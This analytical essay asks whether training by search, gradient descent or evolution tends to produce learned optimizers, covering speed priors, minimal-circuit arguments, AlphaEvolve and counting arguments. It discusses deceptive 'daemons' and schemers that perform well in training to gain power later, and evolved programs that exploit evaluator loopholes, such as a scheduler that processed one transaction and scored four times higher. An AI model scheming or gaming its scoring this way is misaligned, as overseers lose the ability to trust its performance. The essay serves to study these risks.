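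In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested a recurrent network from earlier work that had trained only on loop-free mazes of 9 by 9 cells. With 3,000 iterations, it solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 by 99. It could not have done this by storing routes. The extra iterations let it apply the same weights to much longer problems.

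The network's method looks more like a heuristic than a search. Its outputs agreed on 98.8 per cent of 143,000 test mazes with those of dead-end filling, which fills in every dead end back to the nearest junction and repeats until none are left. In a loop-free maze, this leaves only the route, and the method never has to compare routes. When the mazes had loops, the network failed as dead-end filling does, by leaving the loops in its answer. The match isn't perfect, because the network's accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell to 72 per cent when the starting cell had more than one open neighbour, which dead-end filling handles without difficulty. Adding even a tiny fraction of mazes with loops to the training data greatly improved performance on such mazes, but Knutson and colleagues could not identify the procedure the retrained networks used.

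## How limits on running time favour stored answers

A program that searches has to repeat the search every time it runs, whereas the base optimizer can work out an answer once and store it. Suppose a route-finder takes a million steps to solve a maze, and printing a stored route takes a hundred. Over a thousand runs, the route-finder takes a billion steps and printing the stored route takes 100,000. If every step lowers a program's score, the program with the stored route scores higher, because the steps the base optimizer took to find that route during selection aren't counted. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on running time to work against learned optimizers. The strength of this effect depends on how the score penalizes time.

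### Length plus the logarithm of time

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a score that adds the two costs:

cost(p, x) = ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x)

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to output x. A program's weight is 2^(−cost), which is its weight in Solomonoff induction divided by its running time. Theorists call this kind of weighting a speed prior. Schmidhuber introduced the idea in 2002, and in *The New AI* he describes it as based on the fastest way of describing objects, not the shortest. Demski (2018), in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?*, notes that doubling a program's running time adds as much to its cost as one extra bit of length.

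Two hypothetical programs produce the same output. One is a planner that is 400 bits long and runs for 2^50 steps, which takes 13 days at a billion steps per second. The other uses stored answers, is 430 bits long and runs for 2^10 steps, which takes about a microsecond.

| Score | Planner | Stored answers | Greater weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 400 | 430 | Planner, by a factor of 2^30 |
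| Length + log₂ time | 450 | 440 | Stored answers, by a factor of 2^10 |
| Twice length + log₂ time | 850 | 870 | Planner, by a factor of 2^20 |

The last row is Schmidhuber's original version, up to a constant factor. It comes from a procedure that runs programs in phases, where each extra bit of length halves the number of steps a program gets in a phase. The prior also weights the outputs by program length, so length counts twice. Two scores that are both called speed priors can therefore rank the same pair differently.

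A logarithmic penalty on running time is mild. In this example, running for 13 days instead of a microsecond adds only 40 bits, or five bytes. In the earlier example of a single long maze, the path-finder became shorter than the stored route at 2,000 junctions. If finding a route past L junctions takes L² steps and printing it takes L, the speed prior raises that threshold to about 2,011. A chess program that follows all of Shannon's 10^120 variations gets a time penalty of only about 400 bits, so it still ranks far above a table of 10^43 positions.

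The logarithmic charge for running time matters more when each answer is short and hard to find. Suppose an answer is a 50-bit string that can only be found by trying every string. The search takes up to 2^50 trials, which adds a charge of 50 bits, and storing the answer also adds 50 bits to the program. Storing it wins because the program then needs no search routine. But with 1,000 such answers, storage takes 50,000 bits, while searching takes 1,000 times as long as before and so adds only about ten bits to the charge. When tasks are varied, a logarithmic charge can easily be too small to favour stored answers.

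A commenter on Demski's post objected that searching and storing aren't the only options. For 50 linear equations whose 50 unknowns are each 0 or 1, trying every combination takes up to 2^50 trials. Gaussian elimination takes roughly 50³ steps, or about 17 bits' worth of time, so a speed prior favours it over brute-force search even though it stores no answers. The commenter found a trade-off between time and length more plausible for NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

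Penalizing running time also weakens the argument about agents who evolve inside a short program. In the earlier example, their program was 32 bits shorter than the honest one. Under the speed prior, it loses that advantage if it takes more than 2^32 (about four billion) times as long to run. The speed prior still predicts well in theory. Filan and colleagues prove that its errors grow at most logarithmically with the length of any sequence that some program computes in polynomial time.

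### What counts as fast

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists four measures of speed. For a program that runs step by step, the measures are the average and maximum number of steps over its inputs. For a circuit, which is a network of logic gates without loops, they are the total number of gates (its size) and the number of gates on the longest path from input to output (its depth).

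A strong penalty on circuit depth will often lead to a lookup table, while a penalty on size works against one. A simple lookup table for 20-bit inputs needs only 20 layers of selectors, because each layer uses one input bit to halve the remaining entries, but it contains about a million selectors. A simple rule can be even shallower than a table. For example, a circuit can tell whether a number is odd just by passing on its last bit.

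A preference for speed can also favour heuristics that fail on new inputs. Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, imagines a program that predicts how spheres bounce around in a box. With 1,000 spheres, there are 499,500 pairs that might collide. If the spheres stay near their neighbours during training, a program that checks only nearby pairs is much faster and just as accurate, but it makes errors once the spheres mix. A preference for short programs would favour the general rule of checking every pair.

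Ordinary neural networks have a cap on running time and get no reward for finishing early. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* says in its discussion that training holds time and memory fixed while favouring small weights. The essay gives an illustrative budget of 50 serial steps with 100 million multiplications and additions each, and any search has to fit within it. If evaluating one plan took 50 million operations, the network could evaluate at most 100 plans, many of them in parallel, which would give less than 7 bits of selection. The essay still predicts that search would beat heuristics on tasks such as random mazes, which have few regularities to exploit.

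### Christiano's question about the smallest circuit

A strict enough penalty on computation might exclude dangerous optimizers altogether. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. By "daemon" he meant a system with its own goals that has a reason to predict well, perhaps because it has worked out that only good predictors survive. Search alone does not make a program a daemon in this sense. Under other conditions, a daemon might stop predicting well and choose outputs that serve its goals.

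He suspected the answer was no. Suppose a circuit uses 10,000 gates to make its predictions and another 500 to decide whether predicting well serves its goals, and the decision is "yes" on every input the search tests. Replacing the 500 gates with a constant "yes" would give a circuit that can't decide to stop predicting well. The new circuit would score just as well with fewer gates, so the original wasn't the smallest.

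The deletion removes only the reasoning about whether to perform, so any search for how to perform remains. The argument therefore shows at most that the smallest circuit isn't deceptive, meaning that it doesn't perform well merely as a means to a goal that may later require different behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues make the much stronger conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be an optimizer. The one-player scrambling game from the earlier discussion of heuristics casts doubt on this. A circuit that tries ten sequences of letters and outputs a winning one searches without being deceptive, and it should succeed about 1,023 times in 1,024. Unless SHA-256 has a hidden weakness, it is hard to see how a smaller circuit could do as well without comparing alternatives.

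Christiano also saw an obstacle to proving even the weaker claim. The 500 gates may not form a separate block, because the circuit can mix the decision with the prediction in complicated ways. In the extreme case, cryptography scrambles the whole circuit, and no efficient procedure can turn it into a smaller one that still solves the problem. This rules out most of the obvious ways to prove the claim.

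One commenter replied that the procedure needn't be efficient, since the question is only whether a smaller circuit exists. This is correct, but it doesn't supply the missing proof. Another commenter suggested that every scrambled circuit might have an unscrambled counterpart that is no larger, and that the deletion could start with that one. But a very small circuit may use the same gates for several purposes even if nobody has scrambled it. If the 500 gates also do part of the predicting, replacing them with a constant ruins the predictions.

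### Counterexamples from commenters

Several commenters tried to show that the smallest circuit can be a daemon. One considered a circuit that does as well as humans at leaving descendants in some range of environments. Working out every action from the goal of having descendants takes a lot of computation, so a smaller circuit would aim directly at useful subgoals such as eating tasty food and making friends. It would keep pursuing them even in environments where they didn't help. Christiano agreed, and said that his argument plausibly covers only daemons that perform well as a means to another goal. If the example is right, a limit on computation can produce an optimizer with the wrong inner objective, but that optimizer isn't deceptive.

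Another counterexample involves a circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent knows that the later games will differ from the training games, so it changes its behaviour after training. The smallest accurate predictor may have to contain a copy of the opponent's reasoning, and its predictions could then fail when the opponent wants them to. This suggests that a minimal circuit can contain a deceptive agent when the task is to predict one, but not that selection for small circuits creates such agents in other tasks. Christiano expected that a proof would have to exclude problems with an agent already built in.

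A third attempt fails. The task is to predict what Christiano would say after n steps of thought, for any n up to some limit. An obvious circuit simulates the steps in sequence and uses a selector to output the nth result. A circuit that always outputs the last result needs no selector, so it uses fewer gates. If Christiano resolves never to change his answer on inputs that might occur in training, this smaller circuit still gives the right answers there, and on other inputs he can use the extra steps to plan. But then a circuit that simulates only one step also gives the right answers in training, and it is smaller still.

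The travelling salesman problem, which is to find a short route through a set of cities, provides a subtler case. A brute-force program could favour routes that visit a particular city early by trying them first. When several routes tied for the best score, it would return one that visits that city early. Reordering the candidates needn't make the program larger, so a preference for small programs may not exclude this kind of influence. However, the influence is limited to choosing among answers with equal scores.

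### Hubinger's argument that fast programs may have to learn

Hubinger (2019) gives a more general reply in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. Each task might consist of a set of labelled images and a new image to classify. With enough different sets, the smallest circuit may have to contain a learning algorithm that fits a model to the labelled images and then runs it on the new one. If the learning algorithm picks a deceptive model for any task, the whole circuit behaves deceptively on that task.

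The formal part of the argument turns a collection of tasks into a single task. Let π be the smallest circuit whose average reward over the collection is at least B:

E_T[V_T(π)] ≥ B

where V_T(π) is its expected reward on task T. Now define one large task that begins by drawing a member of the collection at random. The expected reward on the large task equals the average over the collection, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. If it runs a deceptive model on one member, it is deceptive on the large task too.

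A commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the assumption that the circuit searches, so one could substitute any other property a circuit might have on some input. The proof therefore transfers a property from a collection of tasks to a single task without showing that any minimal circuit has it. Hubinger accepted that the result is more general than he had presented it, but said that the story about learning makes its assumptions plausible. The result assumes that the smallest circuit learns at run time and that its learning sometimes produces a deceptive model.

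The case for run-time learning is that, with enough tasks, a learning algorithm takes up less space than stored solutions. One critic asked why the circuit wouldn't contain the best policy for each task and a set of rules for choosing between them. The critic argued that if minimality removes unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should also replace a search with the search's result. Hubinger answered that a minimal circuit has to be small as well as shallow, which works against giant tables, and that it would be hard to beat something like gradient descent at finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. The critic conceded that a table would fail on an unlimited set of inputs but still expected good heuristics to do better than learning.

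Even if Hubinger is right about this, it shows only that the smallest circuit searches through possible models. Deception requires the further assumption that the search finds a deceptive model. He argues that the quickest search would not look for the model that runs fastest, but would probably return whatever is easiest to find. That is likely to be a simple model, and he thinks the simplest models for complex tasks are likely to be deceptive. The pressure for speed then applies to the circuit but not to the model it finds. Hubinger's argument undermines a guarantee that a time penalty would prevent deception, but it doesn't estimate how often deception would occur.

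### What AlphaEvolve evolves when time is generous

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the better-scoring programs in a population. Its evolutionary loop is the base optimizer. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports applying it to 67 mathematical problems. Many of them involve constructing an object with some extreme property. One illustration in the paper is finding a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four.

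The most direct approach is to evolve programs that output such a graph. Many elegant objects can be described by short programs, so searching programs can be easier than searching graphs. But one call to a language model takes far more computation than checking one graph, and an ordinary search can make up for poor guidance by checking many more candidates.

In search mode, each evolved program is itself a search heuristic. It gets a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best construction it finds. One slow call to the language model can then start a fast search through millions of candidates. A program that checks 10,000 candidates per second gets through a million in 100 seconds, which gives about 20 bits of selection by brute force. In a tenth of a second, it would check only 1,000, which gives about 10 bits. Each program tries to improve the best construction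 so far instead of starting from scratch. This can favour broad searches early in a run and small refinements later. The final result often comes from a chain of specialized heuristics, each starting from the construction stored by the one before.

Georgiev and colleagues found that asking a language model for search programs gave much better results than asking it for constructions directly. This supports the premise that searching can beat writing down an answer, even on a single problem, when a program has plenty of time and gains nothing by stopping early. However, the designers told the model to write search programs, so the result isn't evidence that a generous time budget would have produced optimizers without that request.

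The researchers used a different "generalizer mode" to look for constructions that work for every size of a problem. In this mode, AlphaEvolve scores each program on a range of sizes, which they hoped would lead it to a pattern. One of the problems concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found an explicit formula for small Kakeya sets in three dimensions, which works for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Here a wider range of instances led to a direct rule that needs no search. But the researchers had again asked for this kind of program, so comparing the modes doesn't isolate the effect of varied instances or of running time.

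Evolving a population of search heuristics can also produce few new ways to search. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 tasks. The systems most often adjusted numerical constants, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. About 30 per cent of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

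Some newer systems also vary the outer search. *AgentDiscover* (2026) replaces the fixed evolutionary loop with a coding agent that decides how to search. *Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) evolves two populations together, one of programs that solve problems and one of instructions that tell a language model how to improve programs. The second population can also rewrite its own members. Both systems include an optimizer by design, so neither tests whether search would produce one without it being built in.

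### Longer reasoning at run time

Current language models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which relaxes the limit on running time. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated this in 2019, arguing that a program that can save intermediate results has more time to complete a complex search. A network with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens, or fragments of words, before answering can carry out up to a million layers of computation in sequence, compared with 100 if it answers at once.

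That is enough time for a search, but brute force still gains little from it. If proposing and checking one candidate takes 50 tokens, 10,000 tokens cover 200 candidates, or about 7.6 bits of selection. A million tokens cover 20,000 candidates and add only 6.6 bits. Long reasoning therefore helps most when the model has good heuristics for what to try. A model can also spend the extra time on something other than search, such as long division, so long reasoning alone doesn't show that it compares alternatives.

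Memory also makes a time penalty less likely to prevent deception. According to *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a deceptive model that can store its conclusion about what the score rewards doesn't have to work it out again each time. The penalty then applies only to looking up the conclusion.

Run-time reasoning still has to be repeated on every use, so developers have a reason to turn its results into stored heuristics. Ruoss and colleagues did something similar when they trained a chess network on evaluations from an engine that searches. Suppose training a model to answer one type of question directly takes 10^20 operations, and reasoning through each question takes an extra 10^15. Training then takes less computation overall if the model answers more than 100,000 questions. By this arithmetic, stored answers are more efficient for common problems, even in models that can reason for a long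 time, and run-time search keeps its advantage on rare or new problems.

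## Whether a real search process can reach an optimizer

An optimizer can have the highest score in a program space without any practical search finding it. Gradient descent and evolution are local searches, which move by small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues use "reachability" for how hard it is for such a process to find a given program. They argue that training can produce an optimizer only if the score rises more or less steadily along some path to it. Training can cross some dips in the score, but it may never reach the optimizer if every nearby program scores badly.

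### Why half a search routine may be worth nothing

A route-finder has to list the moves open from each cell, record where it has been, back out of dead ends and detect the exit. A program that does only the first two prints no route, so it scores no better than an empty program unless the scoring rewards something short of a route. Hubinger and colleagues expect this difficulty to be common, because optimization algorithms are complex and much of one may have to be in place before it improves performance.

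Suppose the routine has ten instructions, each with 64 possibilities, and the search locks in an instruction as soon as the score shows that it is right. The number of tries then depends almost entirely on when the score rises.

| When the score rises | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| After each correct instruction | 640 |
| After every second correct instruction | 20,480 |
| After the first five together, then after each one | About 1.1 billion |
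| Only when all ten are correct | About 10^18 |

Stepping stones are intermediate programs that each score better than the one before. Chess has a plausible series of them. A program that can judge positions can choose the move that leads to the best one. Extending it to consider the opponent's reply, and then its own answer to that reply, improves its play at each stage.

The scrambling game from the discussion of heuristics has no such series. A program that searches for a winning sequence of letters needs an exact copy of the scrambling function. If one step of the copy is wrong, the program does no better than guessing. A local search would therefore have almost no chance of finding the working program, even though it is the best one for this game.

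### How rare working programs are

Real and colleagues evolved programs that stored the weights when there was a single teacher but learned them when there were many. They also measured how rare good programs are in their search space by generating programs at random and counting those that beat a hand-designed method. For linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data, one program in 10^7 was acceptable. On other simple tasks, acceptable programs were as rare as one in 10^12. These rates correspond to about 23 and 40 bits of optimization. At 10,000 programs per second, a single processor core would take about 17 minutes on average to find an acceptable program at the first rate and over three years at the second.

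Real and colleagues had already narrowed the search space behind these figures, using the same kinds of limits on operations and length as in their teacher experiment. They say random search would have found nothing without those limits.

With the same total number of evaluations, evolution succeeded five times as often as random search on linear regression. Its lead grew on harder tasks, and on data from two-layer teachers only evolution found solutions. But most small runs of evolution still failed. Each tested 10,000 programs, so even at five times random search's success rate, only about one run in 200 found an acceptable program for linear regression.

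Real and colleagues attribute evolution's lead to stepping stones. In their runs on image classes, programs gained one useful feature after another. In another experiment, they started from a working neural network and gave it little time to train. All 30 runs discovered learning-rate decay, which means making smaller corrections as training goes on. When the network had ten times as many passes through the data, only three of 30 runs discovered it. Once a program works, evolution can reliably find a useful addition that requires only a small change.

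In these experiments, evolution found a learning rule, which can be useful before it is complete. For example, a program that adjusts only one of a network's two layers can already reduce the error. A partly built route-finder may not be as useful. The search space also had no loops, so evolution had to discover each layer of a network separately. Real and colleagues suggest that loops or function calls could make deeper structures easier to find.

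### When a language model proposes the changes

Evolutionary systems such as AlphaEvolve can get stuck even though a language model proposes their edits. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) notes that programs have no natural measure of closeness and that their scores form a very irregular, discontinuous landscape. According to *PACEvolve* (2026), successes are rare, so failed ideas fill the history that the model reads and make its next ideas worse. The model can also keep making small refinements and stop exploring.

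Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, used AlphaEvolve on three mathematical problems and concluded that such searches tend to stagnate or exploit loopholes without a smooth score. One problem was to rearrange sets of vectors into a grid in which every column meets a certain condition. Complete solutions were so rare that Bérczi added credit for each valid column. A designer can sometimes add partial credit like this, but has to know what partial progress looks like.

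Restarting a search can help more than running it longer. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search strategies on five tasks, with 40 independent starts of 200 steps each. On a task of scheduling work for language models, one strategy did best with 32 starts of 60 steps, and further steps added nothing. With more starts, the searches also produced more programs that exploited loopholes. On a task of scheduling 100 transactions, two of one strategy's 40 runs produced a program that scheduled only one. The evaluator didn't check for missing transactions, so this program scored about four times as high as any earlier result.

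A language model can also insert a complete search routine in one edit. If it writes the ten-instruction routine correctly once in a thousand attempts, the search needs about 1,000 tries even when only the complete routine raises the score, whereas random mutation would need 10^18.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) show in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* how much a search over programs can gain from the model's knowledge. They compared the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Asking a model for many independent programs and keeping the best did at least as well on four problems. Showing the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, without favouring the high scorers, did at least as well on six. Because of the cost, they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the exact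 counts may be partly luck. Independent sampling was still competitive here, whereas it soon became hopeless in the space that Real and colleagues studied.

Results also depend on the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert hints, among them a recommendation to use a software library of optimization routines. The system matched its developers' published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge. *MadEvolve* (2026), which applies the approach to cosmology, also reports that detailed background knowledge was crucial, although the model did not simply recall whole algorithms from the literature.

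A search guided by a language model can reach familiar kinds of optimizer quite easily, because the model learned about them from programs that people wrote. When such a search finds an optimizer, that is therefore only weak evidence that evolution or gradient descent would find one unaided.

### The dispute over counting arguments

Some arguments predict what training will return by counting the possible results, without considering how training reaches them. On this view, training will probably return whichever kind of program or parameter setting is most numerous among those that fit the training data. The best-known example concerns schemers, models that perform well in training as a way to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) presents it as follows. Many different long-term goals could give a model a reason to scheme, whereas a model that earns high reward without scheming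 needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to select one.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. There are 100 million addition problems with two whole numbers below 10,000, and their answers can take 19,999 values. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on just 992 of these problems. Among all the functions that fit those 992, only one in 19,999 gives the right answer to any given new problem. Based on a count of functions, we would therefore expect the network to fail on new problems, but it learned to generalize.

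Networks can also learn the bad solutions. Other researchers have deliberately trained "poisoned" networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data, and many of these lie close to the good networks that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope blame the reliance on counting solutions on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour any of them. Training favours some solutions, so a raw count is misleading.

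In the discussion below the essay, Hubinger and others objected that this parody should count programs instead of functions, because many different programs can compute the same function. Suppose every program has 100 bits and a general rule needs only 20 of them. The other 80 can take any values, so 2^80 programs compute the rule. A program that memorizes might use 30 bits for the training answers and 60 for arbitrary answers to everything else, which leaves ten spare. There are then 2^60 memorizing functions, each computed by 2^10 programs, for a total of 2^70 memorizing programs. Memorizing functions therefore outnumber the rule by 2^60 to one, but programs that compute the rule outnumber memorizing programs by about a thousand to one.

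On this view, counting programs and preferring short ones are the same argument. One commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost all values for its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is near 0.6. Another replied that you multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probability. That is right, but the answer depends on weights that nobody knows well for neural networks.

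Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict version of the argument either. He notes that people manage to build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't a car. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the possibilities, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run might take over a million steps. The ratio is invented, but the example shows that even an enormous majority of schemer-like goals may not matter much.

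Carlsmith is persuaded by a version he calls the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids it. Belrose and Pope answer that a hazy argument for overfitting would have sounded just as reasonable, and would have been wrong. But training's avoidance of overfitting doesn't show which solution it favors in other cases, such as when a search and a set of heuristics both generalize.

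*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a position in between. It uses Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord. The essay concludes that people should study the selection process. In the discussion, its author accepts that counts provide some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the further the counts are from how training actually works.

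The number of correct programs doesn't determine how long a search takes to find one. In the ten-instruction example, exactly one program in 2^60 is correct in every row of the table, but the search takes 640 tries in one row and 10^18 in another.

Some experiments support using counts of parameter settings to predict what training returns. According to the volume hypothesis, networks that generalize well occupy far more of parameter space than networks that fit the same data but generalize badly. If so, random settings that fit the data should generalize about as well as trained ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found that poisoned solutions occupy much smaller volumes, which could explain why ordinary training doesn't return them.

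Training also has its own biases. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), making networks wider improved trained networks but had little effect on randomly sampled ones. That experiment used small data sets, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) found that the advantage of training over random sampling generally shrinks as the data grow. Volume may therefore predict the results of large training runs better than those of small ones. But these studies compare how well networks generalize, so they can't distinguish a network that searches from one that uses equally good heuristics.

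### What to ask of gradient descent

Gradient descent can adjust every weight at once, so it doesn't have to find the parts of a search routine one at a time. It still needs a slope to follow. Suppose a routine has k parts with strengths w₁ to w_k, and works only to the extent that all of them do. If its output is the product of the strengths and should equal 1, the loss is

L = (1 − w₁w₂…w_k)²

and the slope for the first part is

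∂L/∂w₁ = −2(1 − w₁w₂…w_k) × w₂…w_k.

If every strength starts at 0.1, the slope is about −0.2 with two parts and −0.0002 with five. At first, the five-part routine improves a thousand times more slowly, and if all the strengths are zero it doesn't improve at all. Meanwhile, training will strengthen any simpler component with a steeper slope. Anyone arguing that training will reach an optimizer should therefore be able to describe partial versions of it that already reduce the loss.

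What a network learns early also affects which improvements it can reach later, which is called path dependence. Carlsmith considers the possibility that training moves a model to the nearest goal that earns high reward. The number of goals of each kind then affects which kind is likely to be nearest. If there are a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones within ten miles of someone's house, the nearest is probably Chinese. But if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighbourhood, their number doesn't help. Similarly, there are many ways to write a route-finder, which makes it more likely that one is nearby. But if they all need the same memory and the same way of backing out of dead ends, they may all be equally hard to reach.

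Training can reach an optimizer more easily when the network repeats the same steps. Hubinger and colleagues expect architectures that allow a wide range of computations, such as recurrent networks, to be more likely to produce optimizers. Suppose a network runs a ten-step search in which each step works 90 per cent of the time and one failure ruins the result, so the search succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. Raising a step's reliability to 95 per cent lifts the success rate to 60 per cent if all ten steps use the same weights, but only to 37 per cent if each step has its own. Improving a partly working step therefore increases the success rate much more in a loop, although the step may be part of a heuristic, as it apparently was in the recurrent maze network that filled in dead ends.

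A good heuristic found early can remove most of the training pressure toward search. Suppose a network already solves 95 mazes out of 100 by following walls, and a half-trained route-finder would solve 30. Using the route-finder on every maze would cut the total from 95 to 30. Using it only on the five mazes where wall-following fails would solve one or two more, if it does equally well on those, but the network would also have to learn when to switch. Search may also be impractical early in training. Carlsmith, who credits Christiano with the point, suggests that complexity and extra computation may be a greater disadvantage at that stage, when a model has fewer resources to spare.

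The pressure doesn't always disappear once a heuristic is in place. The chess networks that gained hundreds of rating points from an added search also guided that search, so a heuristic can lead to search as well as replace it. An early solution can also be replaced later, as in the regression networks that first learned a general rule and then switched to stored tasks. It helps to check whether a slightly better search would reduce the errors that remain.

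If the outcome depends on the path training takes, the result of one run is weak evidence about the next. Even if twenty runs from different random starting weights all produced networks that don't search, the chance of getting an optimizer in another run could be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

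## How much the evolution of humans proves

At least one search that moves by small improvements has produced an optimizer. In one lineage, natural selection produced brains that imagine several courses of action, predict the outcome of each and pick the one the organism prefers. The base objective was inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an organism passes on its genes through its own offspring and through relatives who carry the same genes. The learned optimizers are people, who plan to get food, company or status and hardly ever plan to maximize copies of their genes.

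The evolution of humans proves that a search with no foresight can produce a planner. People also cite it as evidence that strong searches tend to produce planners, and that a planner's objective will differ from the base objective. Both claims go beyond what this one case shows.

### What one success leaves open

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the human case to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. But human evolution doesn't show how large a search has to be to find a planner, and natural selection was an enormous search.

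Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate the computing power needed to repeat evolution on computers. They put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10^25. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. Simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would therefore take 10^25 × 1,000 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second. Their own range runs from 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the model is. The most powerful supercomputer of the time performed 10^16.

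Much of evolution's search had nothing to do with intelligence. Evolution also worked on immune systems, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could avoid such waste, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether that would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With that much uncertainty, we can't use human evolution to judge whether a particular training run is strong enough to produce an optimizer.

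### Most lineages do without planning

If strong selection generally produced planners, we would expect to find them in many lineages. Shulman and Bostrom cite counts of 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus), 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 humans. A swimming bacterium compares the food around it with the food a few seconds earlier, and turns less often when conditions are improving. Plants grow towards light and water. These behaviours are heuristics, and selection has acted on the lineages that use them for as long as it has acted on ours.

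This counts heavily against the claim that strong selection produces planners whatever the circumstances. It counts less against the five-premise argument, which applies only where tasks are varied and a planner can run. A bacterium has no brain and may divide within the hour. A plant can't walk away from a bad spot, so it has few options to compare. To test the argument fairly, we would need a list of the lineages that met all the premises and the share of them that evolved planning, but nobody has compiled such a list.

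Squirrels are a harder case for the argument, because they have brains and face a problem that planning would solve. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, imagines a squirrel that understands winter and stores nuts to survive and breed. Natural selection instead produced an urge to hide nuts. According to the supplement, an instinct was far easier to find than a planner, and squirrels had to survive winters before they could evolve a brain able to plan for them. The instinct works even though squirrels fail to recover more than 70 per cent of their nuts in the few studies the supplement mentions. Beavers also act on instinct. They plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced.

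### Animals that seem to plan

Some animals prepare for needs they don't yet have. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans kept a suitable tool for use up to 14 hours later. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens selected tools, and tokens they could exchange for food, up to 17 hours before they could use them. Veined octopuses carry coconut shell halves across the sea floor and later shelter inside them. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty that bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube, though she had not been trained to do this.

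It is less certain whether these animals search through possible futures. The ravens had already received rewards for using the tool, so they may have learned to like it. An octopus could carry shells by instinct, as a squirrel hides nuts. Betty's hook is harder to explain by learned preference or instinct, but the evidence comes from only one crow.

The number of times planning evolved matters more than the number of species that have it. Other apes add little evidence, because they and humans may have inherited the ability from the same ancestors. The other lineages split from ours much earlier. Shulman and Bostrom date our last common ancestor with elephants to about 100 million years ago, and with crows to about 300 million. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. If octopuses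 plan, they almost certainly evolved the ability separately.

Planning may have evolved several times, but only in a small minority of animal lineages, all with large brains for their group. This pattern fits a tendency for planning to evolve under certain conditions better than it fits a general tendency.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Humans are the clearest case of planning, but we can't treat ourselves as a random sample of what evolution produces. Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. In Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life get there. In Hard Intelligence, only one such planet in 10^1000 does. Anyone who asks which is true lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. The observation is certain under both hypotheses, so

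P(we see that intelligence evolved here | Hard) = P(we see that intelligence evolved here | Non-hard) = 1

and it leaves the odds between them where they were. This is the observer selection effect.

The calculation assumes that we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers of some kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. Philosophers call this the Self-Sampling Assumption. The rival Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people exist, in rooms 1 to 10, or a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You learn that your room is among the first ten. Under self-sampling, the small world is now 100 times as likely as the large one, because everyone in the small world has such a room but only 1 per cent of people in the large world do. Under self-indication, the large world started out 100 times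 as likely because it has 100 times as many people, so the two factors cancel and the odds are even.

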